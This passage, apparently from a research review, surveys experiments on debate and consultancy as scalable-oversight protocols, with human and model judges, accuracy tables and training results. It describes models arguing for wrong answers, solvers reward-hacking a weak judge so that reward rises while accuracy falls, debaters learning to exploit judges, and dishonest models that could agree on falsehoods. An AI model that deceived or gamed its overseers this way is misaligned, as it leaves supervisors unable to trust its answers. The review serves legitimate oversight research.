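| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not, but the two changes were about the same size, so it would be a mistake to treat only the improvement as real. Based on the percentages, GPT-5.2 gained 11 correct verdicts out of 198 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12 out of 190.

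Gemma 3 4B lost much more accuracy, falling from moderately above chance to no better than guessing. The other two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became less accurate, but not significantly. If a judge can't evaluate the arguments, a confident case for the wrong answer may outweigh its prior knowledge.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both consultancies and debates. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% in consultancy, ending about two points lower than after debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate didn't outperform consultancy for this judge. That is true of their data, but the margin of error on the difference is at least eight points either way, so debate could still have a lead like the nine points found with human judges.

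The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each technology. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%, and the accuracy of people who held false beliefs of their own rose from 20% to 44%. But the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so the models' verdicts partly reflect how they weighed these two instructions.

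### Does a human persona make a better judge?

Rahman and colleagues got a very different result when they assigned beliefs to model judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 views of their human participants and had it judge the same claims. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, almost the same as the human participants' 70.1%.

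It is hard to see why giving GPT-4o a persona would add eight or nine points, especially when half of the real participants were sceptics. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies' instructions may have differed in how far they overrode the model's own knowledge. A persona could also make GPT-4o read more carefully or doubt the debaters more, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

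Rahman and colleagues think such judges could help supervise frontier models, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself. The claims came from published research on COVID-19, so its training data may have included many of the facts. A supervisor most needs help on questions where the judge lacks that knowledge.

Debate beat consultancy for every kind of model judge in this study. The lead was largest, at 19 points, for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 70.7% after debate. Its accuracy in consultancy must have been about 52%, so it too was little better than a judge who believed every consultant.

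### Code, logic and mathematics

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the proposer and the critic are copies of one strong model. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and the exchange, and decides whether the answer is right. Elasky and colleagues compare this setup with open consultancy.

Their paper covers competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics. The middle columns give macro-F1, where higher is better. "Answer alone" means that the judge saw the proposed answer and no further speeches.

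| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer alone | Accuracy, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 points |
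| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 points |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 points |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. The logic results are the strongest evidence so far that debate can help a model judge when nothing is hidden from the judge. The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong answers, which matters for training because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

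Two of the five gains are in mathematics, but they are weaker than they look because the consultant's speeches made judges worse than they were with the answer alone. Debate improved on the answer alone by about 0.05 for the larger Qwen pair and not at all for gpt-oss.

### A threshold for judges?

The post says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability, and that the level depends on the subject. The programming results fit this. The judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems by itself, while the two that didn't could solve 59% and 52%. But Gemini 3 Flash benefited a great deal on the logic puzzles, even though it could solve only 12.5% of them, so no single solve rate separates the judges that benefit from those that don't across subjects.

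The paper proposes a more specific condition, which is that the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two programming pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. A review of sampled transcripts found that gpt-oss-20B checked the work itself in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. When there was a critic, this judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

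This condition is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from five pairs of models, and both parts of it failed in the same two pairs. It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. By the authors' measure, Qwen3.5-35B was right 87.5% of the time when the critic was right about a program, but only 46.6% of the time when the critic was wrong. Harder questions explain some of the drop, but the authors suspect that judges often just approve the critic's verdict, which would make those judges only as reliable as the critic.

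Judges that saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as those that saw the full exchange, including rebuttals. Together with Kenton and colleagues' result for single rounds, this suggests that a model judge gets most of the possible benefit from seeing the opposing argument once.

### Macro-F1 or accuracy?

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments questioned the choice of macro-F1 in a comment on the post. F1 combines two shares. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts:

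F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for wrong answers. The objection was that it favours judges who use both verdicts about equally often. Suppose half the answers are right and two judges guess at random. One marks answers "right" half the time and gets a macro-F1 of 0.50. The other marks them "right" 90% of the time and gets about 0.40, although both judges are 50% accurate. Since judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, macro-F1 could make debate look better than consultancy even if judges learned nothing from the debate.

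Elasky and colleagues accepted that the score has this flaw, but replied that it explains little of their result. In programming, the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted 79.0% of answers in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would produce a gap of 0.01, but the observed gap was 0.14. They also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. It is zero for any judge who guesses, however often the judge says "right". Debate scored significantly higher on this measure in the same five rows.

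Their reason for avoiding accuracy is also sound, since a judge who always agrees with a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time gets 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The choice of metric changes the size of the effect more than its direction. Debate's five clear gains are between 2.5 and 11 points in accuracy, and between 6 and 16 points in macro-F1.

The same commenter objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't really a debater, and that the set-up is closer to a more complicated grader. The authors agreed that their format isn't adversarial, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when one side tries to deceive the judge.

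### When both answers are wrong

The human experiments leave out the case where both answers are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested it with models in February 2026, in an earlier project that had mostly negative results. In one version, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote and defended a solution to a programming task, and the weaker GPT-5-nano could approve both, one or neither.

When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after double consultancy. It approved 90% of wrong solutions after debate, 39% after double consultancy and 30% when it saw only the code. Elasky and Nakasako think that two confident debaters who answer each other's objections leave the impression that one of them must be right.

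This is a serious problem for debate, but the experiment was narrow. Both solutions were right in 82% of rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. Some solutions marked wrong may have been correct. The researchers had already repaired many faulty tests in this benchmark, but any that remained would tend to mark both solutions wrong, which would make a judge that approved them look worse than it was.

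Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 combinations of task, models and format, and better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers worked as well as either format, or better, in nearly every case. The later project used stronger models. It also dropped the format with two proposers, because neither proposer had much reason to engage with the other's work. A single critic who can call an answer wrong gives the judge a reason to reject it, which may be why the later results were better. Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to say which change mattered most.

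### Asking the debaters to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced debate with a discussion in which two models try to find the truth together. Each model looks for the point their disagreement depends on, and may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The researchers used 620 very hard questions, mostly in science, on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

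| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| *Always taking the stronger consultant's answer* | 64.6% |

The discussion beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judge, and the difference was significant in eight. Debate did very badly, given that one of the two models was always right and a coin toss between them would have scored 50%. According to the paper, the interactive formats generally beat double consultancy, but in its own averages debate scored almost eight points lower than double consultancy. Rebuttals apparently made two good explanations harder for these judges to use.

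However, the judge played almost no part in the collaborative format. The two models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore measures how often the two strong models agreed on the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, but debate is meant for cases where one of them may not be. A judge like this would also accept a falsehood that two dishonest models agreed on.

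The advantage also depended on a weak judge. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one pair of consultants, debate came out about three points ahead. This fits the idea that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate, although the differences were small.

### Can models stand in for human judges?

Three studies had people and models judge the same questions under debate and assigned consultancy. The table shows the judges' accuracy at the end of the session. Some figures were calculated from the papers' percentages.

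| Questions | Judge | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden science-fiction stories | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| | Language models | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| COVID-19 claims | People | 70.1% | 60.0% | 10 points |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 51.7% | 19 points |
| Little-known technologies | People | 57.6% | 48.8% | 9 points |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 76.6% | 2 points |

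Debate did better than consultancy in every row, so model judges seem to be a reasonable guide to which protocol is better, at least when the alternative is assigned consultancy. They are less reliable for estimating the size of the difference. In two of the studies, the gap was about twice as large for models as for people, because a single consultant misled the models so easily. An experimenter who relied on the models would have overestimated how much debate helps human supervisors.

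In the third study, relying on model judges would have led to the opposite mistake. People started near chance and became more accurate with the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 could already answer most of the questions correctly and became less accurate. A model is a better substitute for an uninformed person when neither could have seen the answer beforehand, as with the hidden stories.

A model can be as accurate as people and still reach different verdicts. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o without a persona and the human judges were both right about 70% of the time after debate, but they gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of sessions. If all these figures cover the same sessions, GPT-4o was wrong on about 47% of the claims that people got wrong and 23% of those they got right, so it shared some of their errors and made many others. Giving it the participants' personas made it more accurate,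 but no more likely to agree with them after a debate (66.1%).

Such differences matter most if developers tune a protocol on model judges and then use it with people. They might correct for overconfidence that human judges don't have, or remove the judge's questions from the protocol because models handle them badly. They could also miss arguments that fool people but not models. Model judges are cheap enough that developers can try dozens of designs, but the few that look best still need a test with human judges.

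## What happens as debaters and consultants become more persuasive?

Michael and colleagues predicted that more skilled debaters would make judges more accurate and more skilled consultants would make them less accurate. Experiments with language-model judges partly support this. There is very little evidence from human judges, because most studies used debaters of only one skill level.

For future systems, how judges' accuracy changes as debaters and consultants become more persuasive matters more than the pooled nine-point difference, which describes models from the past few years. If accuracy rose by two points in debate and fell by two in consultancy with each generation of models, debate's lead would grow from nine points to 21 after three generations. If the trends were reversed, debate would trail by three points, and a developer who had chosen it because of today's average would have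 the worse protocol.

### Which side gains more from skill?

The prediction is based on what causes wrong verdicts. A more skilled honest debater would overlook less evidence, and a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide more. But skill also helps dishonest debaters and honest consultants, so the result depends on whether the honest or the dishonest side gains more.

In assigned consultancy, if correct and incorrect consultants become more persuasive by the same number of points, the judge's accuracy does not change. It falls only if consultants improve more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

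If consultants keep getting more persuasive, judges' accuracy eventually has to fall, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. Once a judge believes more than half of consultants, accuracy can't exceed 150% minus the share believed, so a judge who believes 90% of consultants is right at most 60% of the time. Debate has no such ceiling, because a judge who believes one debater has to reject the other.

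### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues tested the prediction with 20 debaters built from four language models. To vary the debaters' skill without training them, they changed how many drafts a debater wrote before another model picked the most persuasive one, a method called best-of-N selection. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading critiques, which helped less than best-of-N selection. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates without seeing the stories.

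Each debater played four matches, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent should win 76% of the time. Each model also got separate ratings for defending correct answers and for defending incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between these two ratings predicts how often the judge will be right.

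Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for models with higher overall ratings. Each model then debated a copy of itself on 400 different questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the trend also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell. Choosing from more drafts made consultants more persuasive, but it helped those defending wrong answers most. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for true answers, so there was more room to improve at arguing for false ones.

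The debate trend partly reflects differences in model quality. Which model a debater used predicted its rating better than anything else, and the weaker models quoted less reliably from the stories. Accurate quoting is a useful skill, but it isn't the kind of persuasiveness people worry about. The trend also depended on which model picked the drafts. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the drafts and judged the debates. When another model picked them, judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with debater skill.

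The fall in accuracy under consultancy is less impressive than it looks. Julian Michael pointed out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. By the limit above, that judge could have been right at most about 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues also fitted their trend line to an added point at which the consultant always wins and accuracy is 50%. That point is correct by definition, so some of the slope is due to arithmetic.

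### Weaker debaters in front of people

Khan and colleagues checked the result with people in January 2024, collecting 519 judgments on 32 questions. They used Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60) as debaters, both weaker than GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141), the debater in their main human test.

People were less accurate after debates between the weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The weaker consultants were also much less persuasive, so people's accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was defending the right or wrong answer.

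This supports the debate half of the prediction, at least for the step from weak models to GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence about stronger models. In the researchers' earlier trials and main test, people's accuracy stayed within a few points whether the debaters were GPT-4 without selection or GPT-4-Turbo with it. The questions changed from trial to trial, which could hide a modest trend, but there is no sign that further selection helped people once the debaters were as good as GPT-4.

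The check is also too small to show a smooth relationship between skill and accuracy. If the judgments were split evenly between two models and two protocols, each accuracy figure is based on about 130 judgments and has a margin of error of about seven points. The two weaker models produced very similar results, although their ratings were further apart than those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that different things persuade people and models. The similarity could also be due to chance, since the measured difference between the two weaker models could be off by ten points. Either way, it is doubtful that a model judge's ratings reliably predict how persuasive a debater will be to people.

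### Training a model to win

Training can teach a model new arguments, while picking the best of several drafts can only bring out arguments it would sometimes make anyway. Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023 and found no significant gain in judge accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to find one, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

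The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate debates from earlier studies. It then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side's answer after each one. Training made the more convincing speech more likely, and the larger the difference in confidence, the more strongly the training target favoured that speech. If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, for example, the target favoured the first by about 80 to 20. They trained a consultant in the same way, but with no opponent.

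The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier experiments and used it as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The training made it better calibrated and less inclined to agree with the consultant, which addresses the main weakness of the earlier consultancy result.

Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The paper gives a p-value below one in a million for the gain in accuracy. The test set had only 433 questions, so the calculation probably counts several debates on each question, and the gain is less certain to carry over to new questions than the p-value suggests.

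Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge's accuracy didn't change. Assuming accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the judge went from believing 54% of correct consultants and 18% of incorrect ones to believing 68% and 32%, an increase of 14 percentage points for each. So with a less gullible judge, the prediction held for debate, but accuracy in consultancy stayed flat instead of falling.

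After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant seemed to quote less. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked debaters from different stages of training almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so much of what the consultant learned may have worked only on the judge it trained with.

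The experiment provides only limited evidence about supervising stronger systems, because the judge was a much more capable model than the debaters. The judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

### How much of the benefit comes from rebuttal?

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% probability after hearing A's consultant, and answer B 90% after hearing B's. In single consultancy, the judge would side with whichever consultant it heard. The average favours B, which had the stronger case.

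In double consultancy, the judge can compare the two cases, as in a debate, but the consultants don't reply to each other. If everything else is equal, any further gain from debate should therefore come from the debaters' replies to each other.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
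| Double consultancy | Both cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

The judge was nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but seven of those points were available without anyone replying. Even the other two may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants hadn't. When the researchers cut debates to one turn, so that nobody could reply, the judge was just as accurate as after two turns. This suggests that the remaining difference comes from debate training rather than the replies.

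Khan and colleagues' model judges were also most accurate after only one or two rounds. But a small model may be bad at rebuttal, and people may benefit more from a good reply than these judges did. None of the human studies in the pooled average included double consultancy, so nobody knows how much of their nine-point difference would remain if debate were compared with double consultancy.

### Training on mathematics in 2026

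The 2026 training studies test whether the model's own answers improve, which is closer to the original debate proposal's purpose than counting correct verdicts.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The model acted as both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In this setup, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one solver with no critic and another that was rewarded for correct answers.

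| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point gain is small, but the results after accuracy peaked are more interesting. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising as it got better at convincing the judge, while its accuracy at mathematics fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. This stability is valuable on tasks where nobody can check the answers, because a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

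Some of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver without a critic might also have taken longer to decline at that pace. But the debaters seemed to stop improving well before training ended, which suggests that they had stabilized rather than that they were declining more slowly.

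The solver without a critic closely resembles Roger's open consultant, which he expected to favour the truth as long as it couldn't predict the judge's mistakes. Here accuracy rose at first, as he would expect, and then fell, presumably because some of the judge's mistakes were predictable.

In a further test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. In another, they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned slowly. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but convincing the judge was harder.

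Rebuttal mattered more here than in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but only with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals when they tested models without training them, but left open whether rebuttals might help during training.

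Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also using mathematics and a weaker judge, and found that the solver's answers became more accurate. The DeepMind researchers point out that this team's starting model could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited how long the model could reason. Debaters in both projects also learned to exploit the judge, and the DeepMind researchers think this will happen by default unless developers restrict the players.

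### Does the critic need to improve too?

Debate is supposed to keep working as models improve because the opponent improves too. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 by applying best-of-N selection to each side separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution. Weaker open models judged them.

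On the programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Also picking the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough.

The DeepMind researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In their early experiments, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The amount of pressure on the solver might explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions applies less pressure than a long training run, in which a solver has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggest a similar explanation, and their 28 problems were too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

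### Has anyone shown the trend with people and strong models?

So far, the training studies have all used model judges rather than human ones. Their tasks are also narrow. Arnesen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend in 2024 and found it on reading comprehension but not on other tasks.

The human evidence comes mainly from two comparisons. Khan and colleagues ran a check with weaker models, and Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with GPT-4. In the second comparison, debate's lead over consultancy was about 13 points larger when humans argued than when GPT-4 did. A recalculated 95% interval for that difference runs from −4 to 29 points, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

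Carro and colleagues tested the most capable debater in any of the human studies, Claude Opus 4.5, but no weaker one for comparison. Debate's lead over consultancy was about the same in their experiment as in the earlier ones with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. If the lead grew quickly with persuasive skill, one might expect it to be larger with Opus 4.5. But the three studies used different questions and different kinds of judges, and Carro and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a much larger lead or none.

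A direct test would use the same pool of judges and the same questions for debate and consultancy, with a weaker model arguing in some trials and a stronger one in others. Detecting a ten-point change in debate's accuracy lead over consultancy would take about 500 judgments in each of the four conditions, or roughly 2,000 in total, assuming accuracy near 80% and independent judgments. That total is about twice the number in Khan and colleagues' main test.

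## Which differences between studies explain their different results?

Eight differences between studies, including debater skill, could explain why debate helped judges in some experiments and not in others. Researchers have deliberately varied only a few of them with human judges. The evidence for the rest comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once.

| Difference | Evidence with human judges | Evidence with model judges | How much it seems to explain |
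|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison protocol | Varied within studies | Varied within studies | A lot |
| Hidden source text | Only suggested by comparing studies | Only suggested by comparing tasks | Perhaps a lot, but it changed along with the comparison protocol |
| Verified quotes | Only suggested by comparing studies | Varied within a study | Overall accuracy more than debate's lead |
| Debater skill | Varied within two studies | Varied within studies | Perhaps the GPT-4 result |
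| Judge ability and selection | Measured, not varied on purpose | Varied within studies | Probably some |
| Prior beliefs | Measured in two studies | Assigned through instructions | No clear effect |
| Time and rounds | Time varied in pilots; one study added a rebuttal | Rounds varied within studies | Little |
| Feedback to judges | Untested in debates | Examples with correct verdicts tested | Unknown |

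### The comparison and the hidden text

The same debates can seem very effective or only moderately effective, depending on what they are compared with. In the main test by Khan and colleagues, judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy, and about 28 points more accurate than with no help. Arnesen and colleagues' model judge did nine points better with debate than with a single consultant, but only two points better than with double consultancy.

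The judge's instructions can change the result. In one of the programming tests by Elasky and colleagues, the judge scored 14 macro-F1 points higher in debate than in open consultancy. With a simpler prompt, its consultancy score rose, its debate score hardly changed, and the gap fell to 7.3 points. Two studies could therefore disagree because one prepared its judges better for dealing with a consultant.

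No debate experiment has varied only whether human judges could read the source. Parrish and colleagues let judges skim the story, but they also used a harder comparison (excerpts for both answers), so either change could explain why they found no benefit.

Debate also did better than consultancy on COVID-19 claims and little-known technologies, where no text was hidden from the judge, so hiding a text isn't essential. Carro and colleagues suggest more broadly that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn a belief. This would explain why people gained from the debates in their study while most models, which already had the facts, didn't. It doesn't easily explain why Elasky and colleagues' judges improved on logic puzzles when they could already see all the information, unless a flaw the judge hasn't spotted also counts as missing information.

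### Quotes without arguments, and arguments without quotes

As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo did best with verified quotes alone, worse with quotes and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues found this order in both debate and consultancy. Their explanation is that an expert who doesn't have to quote can lie more easily, and that prose of any kind helps the side defending the wrong answer. They still used quotes and arguments together in their other experiments because that format is more natural for people to read.

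So quotes clearly matter for accuracy, at least with this judge. It is less clear that they matter for debate's lead over consultancy, because removing them hurt consultancy as well. Human judges had no verified quotes in the experiments on COVID-19 and little-known technologies, and debate still led consultancy by nine or ten points. Fewer verdicts were correct after debate in those two studies (58% to 70%) than in Khan and colleagues' main test (88%). Verified quotes may explain part of that gap, though the questions were also very different.

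### From one round to six

Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from one to six, using 400 questions and model judges. With these judges, more rounds shrank debate's lead over consultancy. In debate, GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In consultancy, judges became more accurate with more rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive as the judge asked more questions. Since accuracy rose, the dishonest ones must have lost more persuasiveness.

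The paper infers from the flat or falling accuracy in debate that dishonest debaters become more persuasive as rounds go on. This is hard to reconcile with the scores GPT-4-Turbo gave when rating drafts for the debaters, which fell from round to round for dishonest drafts and rose for honest ones. Perhaps the main problem was that weaker judges lost track of a long exchange.

There is little evidence on whether more rounds help human judges. In the two-turn study, rebuttals didn't help judges who could open the story, and longer time limits had made little difference in the earlier pilots. No study has varied the number of rounds for people who couldn't see the source. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, seven thought more than three rounds would be useful and none said they usually decided after the first. These answers are preferences, and the results with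 model judges are a reason not to assume that more rounds would help people judge better.

### Good judges and poor ones

Debate's lead over consultancy probably depends on how well judges question a consultant. The regression by Michael and colleagues estimates how much judges varied under each protocol, and the table shows these estimates as accuracies. A "weaker" judge is one standard deviation below average at a given protocol and a "stronger" judge is one above, so different rows may describe different people.

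| Protocol | Weaker judge | Typical judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

When people argued, debate's lead over consultancy was about 20 points for weaker judges and about five for stronger ones. When GPT-4 argued, weaker judges did better with debate and stronger ones with consultancy, so the choice of judges could reverse the result. These figures are rough because they come from at most 19 judges and a model that assumes judges varied least in human debates. But Khan and colleagues saw something similar, as their judges differed more from one another in consultancy than in debate. The extra variation came from sessions with a dishonest consultant.

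Beliefs have a weaker claim, because neither study that measured them was large enough to show whether they change how much debate helps.

Feedback is the least tested of the eight explanations. Michael and colleagues gave it after every session to see how debate works once everyone has learned to do it well, while Khan and colleagues stopped it after training to keep judges from learning during the test. Feedback could shrink debate's lead over consultancy by teaching judges to catch lying consultants, which is plausible given Jones and colleagues' experiments with single advisers. It could also widen the lead by making people better at judging debates.

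Giving AI judges the correct verdicts is loosely similar to giving human judges feedback. Showing GPT-4-Turbo four past debates with the correct verdicts raised its accuracy by six points in Khan and colleagues' tests. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct verdicts from Michael and colleagues' human debates also helped, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

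### What changes when several judges decide?

Most of the experiments used one judge per verdict, but a developer could use several. Khan and colleagues had four to eight human judgments for each question under each protocol, so they could calculate how accurate groups of judges would have been. They tried four methods: taking the most confident judge's answer, taking a simple majority, weighting votes by confidence, and weighting votes by the square of confidence. All four improved accuracy under every protocol. The weighted votes did best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

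That is a large gain, but it comes from only 47 questions, so each question is worth about two percentage points. If a group got 45 of the 47 right, the 95% interval would run from 86% to 99%. If six judges' errors were completely independent and ties were settled at random, a simple majority would be right almost 99% of the time. The actual result is not far below this, so judges' errors on the same question seem to have been fairly independent.

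Debate still led after judges' answers were pooled. Pooling added no more than about ten points to any protocol's accuracy, so a group of judges who had each questioned a consultant would have reached roughly 88% at most, about the same as one judge of one debate. This comparison is a hard test for debate because the consultants on a given question were randomly assigned their answers, so a group of judges had often heard both sides between them.

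Pooling judges' answers can't correct for a misleading debate if all the judges read that same debate. Suppose one debate in ten omits the decisive passage and misleads everyone who reads it, and judges are right 98% of the time on the rest. One judge is then right 88% of the time. A majority of five judges who read the same debate can't be right more than 90% of the time, because a flawed debate misleads all five. If each judge read a separate debate on the question, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each judgment, so their groups had this advantage. They say it is an open question whether pooling helped by cancelling the judges' mistakes or the debaters'.

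Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes afterwards, using their individual answers, so nobody took part in a vote. In the discussion conditions, by contrast, people talked to each other, or to two models, before giving their final answers. Each model on the panels had been told to hold a true or false general belief, and one side had one more judge than the other. The first row of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

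| Judges | How they decided | Accuracy before the debate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Alone | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Three people | Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three people | Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Two to four people | Discussion, then separate answers | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two models | Discussion, then the person's answer | 50.5% | 57.1% |
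| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Seven copies | Majority vote | – | 56.3% |
| Three copies | Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Seven copies | Vote weighted by confidence | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| Three copies | Discussion, then separate answers | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | Discussion, then separate answers | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| Three copies | Discussion until they agreed | – | 44.0% |
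| Three judges from a mix of models | Discussion, then separate answers | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | Discussion, then separate answers | 61.3% | 64.3% |

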